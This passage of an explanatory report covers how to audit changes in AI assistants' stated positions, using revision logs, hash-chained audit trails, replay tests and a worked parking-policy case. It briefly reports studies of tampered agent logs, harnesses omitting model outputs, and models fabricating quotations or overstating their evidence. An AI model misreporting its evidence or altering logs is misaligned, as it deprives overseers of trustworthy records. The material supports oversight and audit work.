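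The paper concludes that people who monitor models should watch stated confidence instead of arguments, but the evidence for this is thin. Two texts about the same man will share most of their facts even if one decisive sentence differs, so comparing them can miss an important difference. Before comparing the texts, Jeripity Venkata also removed phrases such as "the document says", which are where a model would disclose that the document had influenced it. The signal in the confidence ratings was also weak. On obscure questions, whether the model had known the fact beforehand accounted for only about 2% of the variation.

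### Self-critical explanations

An explanation that admits a fault can seem more trustworthy than one that defends the answer. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to their authors, who were 17, 28 and 45. The youngest had written the most formal answer. At the end of each of 603 sessions, Lee revealed the right matches and asked the model to explain its choices. The accuracy figures below are from the version of the task that didn't tell the models where the answers came from.

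| Model | Correct matches (guessing gives 33%) | Average stated confidence | Explanations containing "stereotyp-" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |

DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, least accurate and most confident model. It had many errors to explain, but so did GPT-4o, which hardly ever mentioned stereotyping. The amount of self-criticism therefore seems to reflect how a model writes more than how well it judges. Counting mentions of stereotyping is a crude measure, however, because it doesn't separate self-blame from other uses of the word. The study also used only three texts.

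Lee calls these explanations "non-corrective" in the subtitle, but the experiment did not test whether explaining an error helps a model avoid it. Lee acknowledges that every session started afresh, so no explanation could influence a later answer. A proper test would tell the model about its error, ask for an explanation and then set a new matching task in the same conversation. Until someone runs such a test, an auditor has no grounds for treating an admission such as "I gave too much weight to drivers' complaints" as a correction, so she has to ask the parking question again.

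The study also suggests that a model's stated confidence is not a reliable guide to its accuracy. Across the matching tasks, higher confidence went with slightly better accuracy only for Claude Fable 5. It went with worse accuracy for three models and had no detectable relation to accuracy for the other two.

### What an explanation is still good for

Explanations are worth keeping because readers can check the claims in them. One of Jeripity Venkata's documents placed The Hague in Douglas County. Llama 4 Maverick accepted this and wrote that The Hague was a village in Nebraska. A reader can check a map and see that no such village exists.

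Sometimes an auditor can check a model's explanation using only the material the model was given. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave small open models a question and short profiles of several candidate answers, then asked which candidate they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. In a pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact.

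Rastogi then tested the other complaints by adding the missing information. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B ruled out a film because the film's profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death and asked again, and the model switched to that film. When the added sentence was about a Chilean football league, the model kept its original choice and repeated its complaint.

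The main run of that comparison covered 387 cases and three models. Among the cases where only one of the two sentences moved the choice, the relevant sentence did so 3.57 times as often as the irrelevant one (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 8.26). The stated reasons therefore seem to have had some influence on the choices. But the result was not significant with three other models, or with the original three when they chose from six candidates instead of four. In the six-candidate version, even an irrelevant sentence moved the choice more when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate's profile than to the profile of a candidate the model had never mentioned. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, some of that effect would have looked like support for the stated reason.

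The researcher can do the same with parking. If the assistant says it lowered its rating because no study covers cities with good public transport, she can supply one that does and compare its effect with that of an equally long study on another subject. If the assistant instead attributes the change to something already in the conversation, she can replay the question without it. Either way, she can use the explanation to choose which condition to change first, which saves time when a long conversation contains dozens of possible causes.

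An auditor should collect a model's explanation of its change while the model is still available, and log it as the model's claim, separate from what she observed. She should ask for it last, or in a copy of the conversation, so that it can't influence later answers.

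## What a record of a change should contain

A *revision log* is a running record of changes of position, including what preceded and prompted each one. There seems to be no accepted standard for logging a language model's stated positions. The closest examples are the logs that some software agents keep when they change a stored claim.

### Logs that software agents already keep

Cochinescu gives every stored claim a provenance tag, which shows whether the claim came from the model's weights, a document store, a rule of inference or a user. The software assigns the tag according to how the claim arrived, so the tag doesn't depend on a model's guess. The tag also limits how firmly the software may state the claim. At a confidence of 0.75 or more, the software states claims from the weights or the document store without hedging, but it still hedges claims that came from inference or a user.

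Suppose the software holds, with confidence 0.9, that Riverton requires parking spaces, and a user says that the city abolished the rule. If the document store doesn't support the user's statement, the software keeps its claim and logs the refusal, but doesn't tell the user that it disagrees. If the store does support the statement, the software changes the claim, logs the change and tells the user that it was wrong. It can say that it was wrong only when the log contains a matching entry for an accepted change.

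Cochinescu tested this with a very small model (0.5 billion parameters) in 120 scripted conversations about 60 countries. All 42 changes that the software marked as admissions had a matching entry. The design guarantees this result, so the test confirms only that the code works, not that the admissions were accurate. Users saw an admission in 31 of the 42 cases, and in 10 of those the software took back an answer it had not given earlier in the conversation. In the other 11 cases, a retrieved document had overturned a stored claim and the user got an ordinary answer, so someone who read only the conversations would have missed those changes.

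When users corrected a claim that the software already held, it accepted 12 of 27 true corrections (0.44) and 19 of 131 false ones (0.15). Cochinescu separated these cases after seeing the results. The software's design also largely explains the difference, because it accepts a correction to a confident claim only if the document store supports it, and the store was mostly right about the 34 countries it covered. When users "corrected" a claim that the software did not yet hold, it accepted every correction, including all 62 false ones.

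Three of the targets that Cochinescu set in advance were missed:

- The firmness of the software's wording was supposed to match its accuracy better than two simpler versions did. A version that stated everything flatly scored far better, partly because about 90% of its answers happened to be right, which was the figure the scoring assumed for flat statements.
- A version without a store was supposed to contradict itself at least 3 percentage points more often than versions with one. The difference was 2.9 points.
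- The provenance tags were supposed to reduce confident false statements by at least 2 points. They reduced them by 1.2.

Provenance tags missed their target, but this matters less for an audit than for a product. The tags help an auditor trace a claim to its source even if they hardly improve the answers.

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) describes Nous, a memory system that stores a set of probabilities for each attribute of a person or thing. When a new observation changes these probabilities, Nous saves a record called a *delta*. It contains the person or thing, the attribute, the probabilities before and after, a measure of surprise, the time, and the text of the evidence.

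Suppose Nous gives a probability of 0.90 that Riverton's parking rule is in force, 0.08 that the city has abolished it and 0.02 that its status is unknown. It then reads that the city has abolished the rule. The surprise, in bits, is

−log₂(0.08) = 3.6

A report that matched the most probable value would have a surprise of only 0.15. Nous then applies Bayes' rule. With the setting that Singh uses as an example, it assumes a 99% chance of seeing this report if the rule is gone and 0.5% under each alternative:

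new probability = (0.99 × 0.08) / (0.99 × 0.08 + 0.005 × 0.90 + 0.005 × 0.02) ≈ 0.95

One report raised the probability from 0.08 to 0.95. If the log kept only the latest value, readers could not see how much that value depended on the report.

The calculation also shows why the record needs to include the source's reliability. Singh found that Nous did no better on ordinary conversations than a rule that always accepts the latest statement. When Nous also had an estimate of each report's reliability, it did better on a test with contradictory and outdated reports, scoring 100 against 67. Estimating reliability from wording alone was risky, since one confidently phrased false report scored 0.96. Singh therefore caps a report's reliability at the level its origin warrants.

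Stored probabilities in Nous also fade towards uncertainty when no new observation arrives. Nous saves a delta only when it processes an observation, so it doesn't record the fading separately. An auditor could detect the fading only by comparing the probability at the end of one delta with the probability at the start of the next.

For each belief, Li and colleagues store its strength, the uncertainty about it, the evidence for it, the reliability of the sources and a score for how open it is to manipulation. A language model first reads the incoming message and proposes a change, with the evidence for it. The software then checks the evidence and traces each report to its origin, so that three articles about one survey don't count as three independent sources. Finally, it accepts the change, reduces it, holds it until someone can verify it, or rejects it. The software records the evidence,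 the checks and the decision.

The largest change it allows is

limit = η × *Q* × (1 − *u*) × (1 − *r*)

where η sets the scale, *Q* is the quality of the evidence, *u* is the uncertainty about the proposition and *r* is the risk that the message is manipulative. With η at 1, evidence of quality 0.6 and a risk of 0.1, an agent with an uncertainty of 0.2 can change its belief by up to 0.43. An agent with an uncertainty of 0.8 can change it by only 0.11. This seems backwards, because the less an agent knows about a question, the more it should learn from good evidence.

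In early tests, the prototype reduced the share of unsafe answers that got through from 67.9% to 8.2% on 1,013 requests designed to draw deceptive answers from a model. It wrongly blocked 1.0% of an initial set of 100 harmless requests and 2.5% of a larger set of 1,013. In 400 tests of whether an agent chose a safe tool, unsafe choices fell from 6.5% to none, but a simple list of trusted tools did equally well.

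A four-round test is more informative about what to record. Without the prototype, an agent accepted 74 of 240 unsafe changes. With it, the agent accepted none, and the prototype blocked none of the 219 legitimate changes the agent had approved. When the researchers switched off the checks for shared origins and for small changes that add up, the agent accepted all 74 unsafe changes again. This supports recording both the origin of each report and the full history of a belief. But the researchers switched off the two checks together, so the test can't show how much each contributed. They had also designed the cases to include shared origins and small changes that add up.

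All three systems log changes to a store of claims, not to the answers a model gives. If a provider replaced the parking assistant's model, the assistant's answers could change while the store and its log stayed the same. None of the three published formats includes the wording of a question, the model identifier or the system prompt.

### The fields and what each is for

A record of stated positions also needs those fields. The list below combines the useful parts of the three systems with what an auditor needs to rule out chance and compare causes. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

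| Field | What an auditor cannot find out without it |
|---|---|
| Proposition | Whether the earlier and later answers concern the same claim |
| Exact wording, answer format and settings | Whether the position changed or only the way of asking |
| Every repeated answer, including refusals | Whether the difference is larger than chance would produce |
| Position before and after | The direction and size of the change |
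| Dates of measurements and of known events | Which events came early enough to be a cause |
| Model identifier | Whether the same model gave both sets of answers |
| System prompt | Whether somebody changed the model's standing instructions |
| Context and memory | Whether the conversation or a saved note influenced the answer |
| Evidence with its provenance | Whether the evidence exists, and whether several reports share an origin |
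| Stated reason | Which explanation the model gave, and so which one to test first |
| Approval | Whether anyone authorised the change, and what the decision covered |
| Positions challenged but kept | Whether the model responds to good evidence and resists pressure |

A record should store the proposition and its wording in separate fields, because several wordings can test the same proposition and a small edit can change the proposition. For example, a model can justifiably give different answers to "Cities should abolish parking minimums" and "Riverton should abolish parking minimums." The record should also include the full text of each answer, since a later auditor may want to score it by a better method.

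A record should include the model identifier for each answer, because one conversation can contain answers from two models. When OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer ones. If a user had asked about parking on 10 March and again in the same conversation on 12 March, a record with one identifier for the whole conversation would list the wrong model for at least one of the answers.

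A record must trace the evidence for a change back to the original observation, because people and models repeat reports, and several reports can come from one observation. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave small models artificial yes-or-no questions with several reports. The prompt stated which reports were new observations and which only repeated an earlier one. They then added eight reports that contained no new evidence, each quoting the model's own previous score. After ordinary training on the task, Qwen3-4B's answer shifted by an average of 1.01 in log-odds, enough to move a credence from 0.70 to 0.87. Extra training to ignore repetition reduced the average shift to 0.09, which would move a credence from 0.70 to about 0.72.

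The models in this experiment were shown where each report came from and still gave weight to repetition. So even if a report is labelled as a copy in an assistant's context, an auditor should work out for herself how much independent evidence there was.

The approval field should record who made the decision, what they decided, and why, because approval of a new system prompt may not cover a resulting change of position.

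Outsiders will not be able to fill in every field. For example, a user of a public chat assistant usually cannot see who approved an update. Li and colleagues' software marks missing information about a source as "unknown". The same rule would work here and would avoid blanks, which could mean either that there was no approval or that nobody checked.

### A sample entry

In this invented entry, the planning consultancy mentioned earlier runs its own assistant on another company's model, so it can see the system prompt and the document store.

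| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposition | Cities should abolish minimum parking requirements. |
| Wording, format and settings | Four saved wordings, ten answers to each. Choice of "support" or "oppose". Temperature 1 on every date. |
| Answers | All 120 texts saved. No refusals. Support by wording: 8, 9, 8 and 7 in March; 5, 6, 5 and 4 in September. |
| Before and after | 32 of 40 in support on 3 March, 20 of 40 on 8 September (*z* = −3.0). An extra check on 25 August found 31 of 40. |
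| Known events | New document added on 2 September. System prompt changed on 4 September. |
| Model identifier | The same fixed snapshot on all three dates, as named in every response. |
| System prompt | Version 14 until 4 September, then version 15. Both texts saved. Version 15 adds: "Give a balanced view of local political questions." |
| Context and memory | A new conversation for each answer. Memory off. Document search on. The new document appeared in the search results for 38 of the 40 September answers. |
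| Evidence and provenance | A city transport report on drivers parking in side streets, published on 28 August. It uses the same residents' survey as a news article that has been in the store since May. |
| Stated reason | "A new report shows that drivers are crowding into neighbouring streets." The assistant gave this reason in a copy of one September conversation, after all the answers were complete. |
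| Approval | The head of client services approved version 15 on 3 September, to make reports on local politics more balanced. The approval does not mention parking. |
| Challenged but kept | 16 June: a client objected five times without giving evidence. The assistant supported abolition before and after. |
| Status | Reliable change. Cause not established. |

The assistant's explanation mentions only the report, so someone who read nothing else might record the change as a justified revision. Someone who looked only at the system prompt might blame its instruction to be balanced, which could plausibly produce an even split by itself. The entry shows that the report and the instruction arrived within two days of each other, and that the report was not entirely new evidence, because the store already held an article about the same survey.

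The check on 25 August narrows the fall to a two-week period. Without it, anything that happened after 3 March could be the cause. The consultancy also saved both system prompts and the report, so an auditor can test each one separately.

### What developers publish

The approval and the system prompt are the hardest fields for an outsider to fill in, but developers publish some material that helps. The most detailed example is OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI publishes the source text on GitHub, where an auditor can compare two versions line by line, and says it plans to publish new versions there regularly.

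Some of the changes directly concern how a model revises its positions. According to OpenAI's release notes, the version of 18 August 2026 clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. If a model began to resist users' false claims more firmly that autumn, this clarification would be a plausible cause to investigate. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party list, records a further update on 29 October that includes guidance on memory and personalisation.

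According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from several departments approves the final text. OpenAI argues that published rules constrain change because every change to them has to be explicit. This constrains the rules, but a model's behaviour can change while the rules stay the same. OpenAI acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the document. It also says that the text usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead and that training may lag behind the text, so the date of a new rule isn't necessarily the date when any model began to follow it.

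OpenAI released Model Spec Evals along with this explanation, a set of test scenarios that measure how well its models follow the document. The company also charts the results for several models over time, which could help an auditor find out when models began to follow a rule. But the scenarios test older models against more recent rules, so an older model may score low partly because some of those rules did not exist when OpenAI trained it.

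Changes to the system prompt are harder to follow. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to further transparency when it significantly adapts behaviour in its own products, for example through system messages or because of local laws. OpenAI's notice of the system prompt change on 22 January 2026 omits the new text, so an auditor can't use the notice to test whether the prompt affected answers about housing.

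Companies sometimes learn about a change only after it has happened. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning at its "Extended" setting. It restored the setting on 4 February and explained the mistake in its release notes. Until then, anyone who had logged a change of position in January would have had no reason to suspect this setting. A good log therefore lets people add information later without overwriting the original entry, and records both when an event happened and when it was logged. Releasebot similarly gives two dates for the October update, the one in the source and 6 November, when it first detected the notice.

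OpenAI also withdrew a version of o4-mini in June 2025, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. A log that compared only May with July would miss both the release and the withdrawal. OpenAI's *Changelog* gives software developers dated notices of new models and features, but none of these publications shows how a model answered questions about parking, or any other policy, before and after an update.

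In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to interview each model before retiring it, record all the responses and keep them with the model's weights. It also promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps go beyond anything seen at other AI labs.

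The interviews cover the model's own development and use, and its preferences about future models. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement but asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews, and Anthropic did so. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. It asked for somewhere to publish its reflections, and Anthropic gave it a newsletter.

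Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* warns that interviews are an imperfect way to learn a model's preferences, since the context can bias its answers. The model's confidence that the interview is genuine may also affect them. Asking about parking just once would have the same problem. But a company that already interviews a model before retirement could easily also ask it a fixed list of policy questions, repeating each one forty times in new conversations. Those answers would give later auditors a baseline.

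The saved weights may be even more useful, because Anthropic could use them to ask an old model new questions. Outsiders usually can't question a retired model, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the loss of access for ongoing and comparative studies among the disadvantages of retirement. Opus 3 is an exception, since paying users of Claude's chat application can still use it and others can request API access.

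### Privacy and cost

A log of scheduled questions contains no personal information if the company asks them in new conversations with memory off. Privacy becomes a problem when an assistant changes its position while talking to a user, because an auditor then needs the user's messages and any saved notes, such as the one about the researcher's shop. Li and colleagues also worry about "mental privacy", because a system that records what sways people could reveal how stable their beliefs are and how easy they are to influence. They recommend limiting access to particular purposes, keeping the records only briefly and letting users contest them.

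Deleting records quickly protects users' privacy but prevents anyone from reviewing a conversation months later. A reasonable compromise is to keep the scheduled measurements for years and delete users' conversations after a short, fixed period unless somebody disputes an answer. Before deleting a conversation, the company could make a copy that replaces the personal details with invented ones, for example by changing a researcher to a bookseller. If the assistant's answers change in the same way with the invented details, the company can keep the copy and delete the original.

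Writing log entries takes very little time. In Cochinescu's system, the bookkeeping for a whole conversation of 24 turns took a median of 0.08 milliseconds, while the model took a median of 107 milliseconds to produce one answer. Repeating questions takes the most computation. Cochinescu's software generates eight extra answers to estimate its confidence in each new fact. By the calculation in the earlier table, a company that tracks 200 questions and wants to detect falls from 80% to 50% needs 93 answers to each, which is 18,600 per round, or 223,200 a year if it asks every month. Most companies would presumably check a shorter list often and ask the rest after an update or a suspicious result.

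Reviewers' time may cost more than collecting the model's answers. If software logs every small disagreement between a user and an assistant, the important entries will be hard to find. It makes sense to save scheduled measurements automatically and have people complete the remaining fields only when a change is reliable or somebody complains about it.

### The pull towards never changing

A log can also create a bad incentive. If a company has to explain every change but not why a position stayed the same, the easiest way to avoid explaining anything is to make the model's positions hard to change. The parking assistant could then ignore good studies for years without adding an entry to the log.

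Tests of existing systems show how this could happen. Cochinescu's software rejected most false corrections of claims it held, but it also rejected 15 of the 27 true ones. Li and colleagues measured the trade-off in their prototype at different levels of strictness. At one setting, 6.7% of deceptive requests still led to an unsafe answer, and the prototype wrongly blocked 3.0% of harmless requests. At a much stricter setting, the first figure fell to 1.8% but the second rose to 18.7%. A company that counted only unsafe answers would choose the stricter setting, although this test involved requests rather than changes of position.

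Huang and colleagues guarded against this mistake by also testing whether their model still responded to new observations, since a model that ignored every report would have passed their test of resistance to repetition. It responded about as accurately as before the extra training. A company can do the same by occasionally giving its assistant strong new evidence and logging the result, whether or not the position changes.

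For this reason, entries for positions that a model kept need almost as much detail as entries for changes, especially a description of the challenge. Keeping a position after a client objects five times without evidence is a good sign. But if the assistant reads three independent studies that found no fall in rents, and its credence that abolition lowers rents stays at 0.70, the log should flag that for review too.

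## Reviewing a record, from entry to verdict

Suppose an outside auditor receives the planning consultancy's sample entry, which records a fall in support for abolishing parking minimums from 32 to 20 answers out of 40 and gives the cause as "not established". She can review it in six steps:

1. Check that the log is intact and complete.
2. Find out whether the model or its configuration changed.
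3. Check that the change of position is reliable.
4. Check that the cited evidence exists and supports the change.
5. Try to reproduce the change by *replay*, which means asking the same question again under the recorded conditions and changing one condition at a time.
6. Check that the assistant's positions on related questions agree with the new one.

The later steps depend on the earlier ones. For example, replaying a forged system prompt would be pointless, and so would looking for the cause of a change that chance could explain. The steps come from separate proposals, and nobody appears to have validated the sequence as a whole.

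### Agreeing on the claim

Before the auditor reads any records, she and the consultancy should agree on what would settle the matter. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) adapts this rule from professional assurance work. A claim is auditable if it specifies a policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

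The claim "Our assistant changes its advice only for good reasons" doesn't specify the propositions, the dates or what counts as a good reason. An auditable version would be that every reliable change on a listed set of propositions between 3 March and 8 September followed either new evidence that supported it or a written approval that covered it. One clear exception contradicts such a claim. Supporting it requires proof that the log captured every change and that each one complied. Otherwise, the verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

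Zhao illustrates the verdicts with an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its software agent sends. For one email, the only sign of approval is a confirmation in the agent's own interface log. The separate server that issues permissions has no record of a matching one, which contradicts the claim if the server's log is complete. For another email, a storage migration destroyed the server's log for the relevant hour, so the verdict is undecidable because the approval may have existed. Zhao has not tested the method on real audits.

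### How a hash chain reveals edits

Many proposed audit logs use a *hash chain*. A hash function turns any text into a short, fixed-length code called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash, and even a tiny edit produces a different one. For a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

To build the chain, the software hashes the first entry together with a fixed starting word. It hashes each later entry together with the previous hash, so every hash depends on all the earlier entries. The table shows part of the consultancy's log, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

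| Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March: 32 of 40 in support | START | 7c1e |
| 25 August: 31 of 40 in support | 7c1e | b904 |
| 4 September: system prompt version 15 | b904 | 2f6a |
| 8 September: 20 of 40 in support | 2f6a | e853 |

If someone changes the March result to 22 to hide the fall, the auditor will no longer get 7c1e when she recalculates the first hash. If the forger also replaces 7c1e with the recalculated hash, the new hash won't match the second entry, which still contains 7c1e. Deleting, inserting or reordering entries in the middle of the log also breaks the chain.

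A forger who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash after the edit, and the chain will pass. Removing the latest entries is even easier. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If the consultancy deleted the entry for 8 September, the other three would still pass.

The company can fix both problems by regularly giving the latest hash and the number of entries to an outside party. A rewritten or shortened log will then not match that party's records. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the operator keeps the only log, readers still have to trust the operator. Each handover protects only the entries that exist at the time, so monthly handovers would leave new entries unprotected for up to a month.

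Hash chains take little computing time. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small Python library, released in July, that keeps such a chain. Recording an event took 22.42 microseconds, 93 times as long as adding it to an ordinary list (0.24 microseconds). But a model typically takes thousands of times longer to answer a question than the library takes to record an event. Checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds.

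Nakrani also made 2,000 random changes to stored chains (500 each of edits, deletions, insertions and reorderings), and the library detected all of them. Nakrani notes that this result follows from the design, so the test confirms only that the code works. Deleting the final event wouldn't break any link, so Nakrani presumably deleted only earlier events.

### What a valid chain cannot prove

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when written, or that no entries were left out. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, demonstrated both problems with the coding agent aider. They added a hash chain to the log kept by its *harness*, the software that runs the agent and calls its tools. In 14 runs they made the harness omit the model's reply from the log, and in another 14 they made it add a sentence the model hadn't written. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

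Logs can also be incomplete without sabotage. Another coding agent, SWE-agent, left some of the model's tool calls out of its logs in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Its harness had rejected some replies without recording the replies or the rejections.

Reading the log carefully is a poor way to find such problems. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had tampered with them. Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. When three people read each record, the majority identified 37% of the altered ones and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals.

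Comparing each record with a second record kept outside the harness worked much better. In one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, this method found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records.

Zhao proves that some independent record is necessary to show that a log is complete. In the parking case, the consultancy's log would be the same whether it took only three measurements or took a fourth in July and left it out, so nobody can conclude from the log alone that it is complete. Hash chains and signatures don't help, because they cover only the entries in the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another tamper-evident log, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

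The consultancy runs its assistant on another company's model, so the provider's usage records could serve as a second record. If the consultancy uses a separate account for scheduled measurements, those records should show only the requests for the 120 saved answers and the one question about the assistant's reasons. Requests in July would reveal a missing measurement. Extra requests on 8 September might mean that the consultancy asked more than forty times and kept the answers it preferred.

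### Checking the model and its configuration

To find out what changed around the assistant, the auditor needs records of the company's decisions and technical changes. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, proposed a system for this in January. It has three layers:

- **Capture.** Small programs called emitters create a record whenever the company trains, tests or deploys a model, or changes its settings. People enter approvals, exceptions to the rules and formal statements.
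- **Store.** The system puts all these events in one hash-chained log.
- **Use.** Auditors verify the chain, filter the events by model or deployment, and export the ones they need.

Every event has the same basic fields, including the time, the event type, the person or program responsible, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, and the hashes. Because approvals and technical changes are in the same log, the auditor can check that the approval of version 15 on 3 September came before its deployment on 4 September.

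The approval should also include a hash of the exact prompt. Otherwise, it might show only that the head of client services approved "a more balanced prompt", and not that he had seen the sentence about local political questions. Zhao similarly requires email approvals to identify the recipient and the attachment.

Ojewale and colleagues built a Python library that implements part of this design. They describe the extra computation as modest but give no measurements. The component that monitors a live service stores hashes of requests and answers, with an optional short preview. An auditor can't work out the model's position from a hash, so these records can't replace the full text of the scheduled measurements.

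In the parking case, the auditor compares the model identifiers, system prompts, sampling settings and document stores for each date. Only the system prompt and document store differ. The provider could still have changed something while keeping the same identifier, so she should also look at any one-token tests from that period.

### Coding free-text answers

The consultancy's assistant had to answer "support" or "oppose", so the auditor only has to count the answers and confirm that the fall is reliable. Ordinary conversations take more work because someone has to decide, for example, whether "abolition has worked in several cities, but residents may object" counts as support. The auditor should first write rules for a few categories, such as support, opposition, neither and refusal, with examples of each.

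Judges who know the date of an answer may find the change they expect, so the auditor should shuffle the March and September answers together and remove dates and model names. Some answers will still reveal their date, since one that cites a report from August can't come from March. Afterwards, she can ask the judges to guess the dates. If they do much better than chance, they could still tell when some of the answers were written.

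Two judges should score each answer independently, and a third should settle disagreements. The judges can be people or models. Dai and colleagues used models from three companies to grade other models' answers about faults in software. The graders didn't know what material each answer was based on, and an answer counted as correct if at least two of them accepted it.

Judges can agree often by chance if most of the answers are alike. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

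κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges score 80 answers as support or not, and agree on 68 of them (85%). One finds support in 53 answers and the other in 51, so their expected agreement by chance is

(53/80 × 51/80) + (27/80 × 29/80) = 0.54

and kappa is (0.85 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.67. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than chance.

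Two models can also agree because they make the same mistakes, so people should score a sample too. When three people regraded some of the answers in Dai and colleagues' study, they were stricter than the models, but the ranking of the tested systems stayed the same.

A judge whose errors depend on writing style can report a change in position when only the style has changed. Suppose the assistant supports abolition in 80% of its answers in both March and September but hedges more in September. If the judges miss 5% of the supporting answers in March and 20% in September, they will report a fall from 76% to 64%. Leniency does little harm to the comparison if it is the same in both months, so after the scoring the auditor should compare the judges with the human coders separately for each month.

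### Checking the cited evidence

The assistant said it changed its position because a new report showed drivers crowding into neighbouring streets. The auditor should get her own copy of the report from the city and compare its hash with that of the consultancy's stored file.

*AuditWeave* is designed for this kind of check. It can link a conclusion to the model's output, the search results and the source documents behind it, and identify each document by its hash. The links show what material the assistant received but not what influenced it. A hash can't restore a lost document, so the consultancy should keep the report itself.

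The auditor then looks for the passage that supports the assistant's claim. If the assistant quoted the report, the auditor can start with a text search. Dai and colleagues asked three models to quote the passages they relied on, and 4%, 7% and 15% of the quotations did not appear in the material. The models also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence came from something other than the agent's own words.

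Even if the report exists and contains the claim, it is weak justification for so large a fall, because the store already held an article about the same survey. Support was still 31 out of 40 on 25 August. If the searches had returned the article by then, the assistant had already received the survey's findings without changing its position.

### Working out the cause by replay

Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail shows the order of events but not their causes. The consultancy added the report on 2 September and changed the prompt on 4 September, so either change could explain the result on 8 September.

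The provider still offers the same snapshot of the model, so the auditor can test each combination of prompt and report. She collects forty answers per combination, using the original wordings and settings. She switches between the combinations throughout the day so that any change on the provider's side affects them all about equally. The invented results below show how many of the forty answers support abolition.

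| | Without the new report | With the new report |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt (version 14) | 32 | 30 |
| New prompt (version 15) | 22 | 20 |

Two of these combinations repeat the original measurements. The old prompt without the report gives 32, close to the 31 from August, and the new prompt with the report gives 20, as in September. So the recorded conditions are enough to reproduce the drop. If the new prompt with the report had given 31, the auditor would have to look for something missing from the record.

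The new prompt lowers support by 10 answers, both without the report (from 32 to 22) and with it (from 30 to 20). The report lowers support by 2 answers under either prompt. So the prompt accounts for 10 of the 12 lost answers.

To check these effects against chance, the auditor can average the two comparisons for each one. The standard error of the average difference is

½ × √[(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 40] = 0.073

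The prompt's effect is 0.25 / 0.073 = 3.4 standard errors, well past the usual threshold of 1.96. The report's effect is 0.05 / 0.073 = 0.7 standard errors, which is too small to distinguish from noise. The report may still have had an effect, since the results are compatible with anything from a fall of 19 percentage points to a rise of 9. Reliably detecting a real fall of five points would take about 660 answers per combination.

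The auditor needs to test all four combinations because the two changes might work together. Suppose either change alone left support at 31, and only the combination of the report and the new prompt lowered it to 20. If she tested removing only one of them, support would return to 31 and she would blame the one she removed, even though the drop required both.

### Comparing related positions

The auditor should also ask the assistant whether cities should *keep* minimum parking requirements. The assistant opposes abolishing them in 20 of 40 answers, so it should support keeping them in about 20 of 40. If it supports keeping them in only 9, it is inconsistent, and its answers to the original question are a poor summary of its position.

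The auditor can also ask factual questions under both prompts. The new prompt contains no information about housing, so the assistant's estimate of how abolition affects rents should stay the same. She can test other local issues, such as bus lanes, in the same way. If support for most of them moves towards an even split, the instruction to be balanced probably has a general effect. If only the position on parking changes, she should look for another explanation, such as something in the store that interacts with the new prompt.

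### Reaching a verdict

The prompt contains no evidence or argument about parking, so the change isn't a justified revision. It is an authorised change if the consultancy intended this effect, and drift otherwise.

In his approval, the head of client services asked for more balanced reports but didn't mention parking. If he now says he meant to include it, that is weaker evidence than a document from before 4 September, such as one showing that he saw the effect on parking in test results before he approved the prompt.

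The new behaviour may not be balanced. An assistant that has to choose "support" or "oppose" can't give both sides in a single answer, so the auditor should read the reports it writes for clients. If they set out both sides, the approval plausibly covers the change. If half firmly recommend abolition and half oppose it just as firmly, the assistant is giving different clients opposite advice by chance, which nobody approved.

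If no record establishes what the consultancy intended, the auditor should report that the prompt caused most of the change but that she can't determine whether the change was authorised. She should also report that the missing record is a statement of which positions the approver expected to change.

### When the old model is gone

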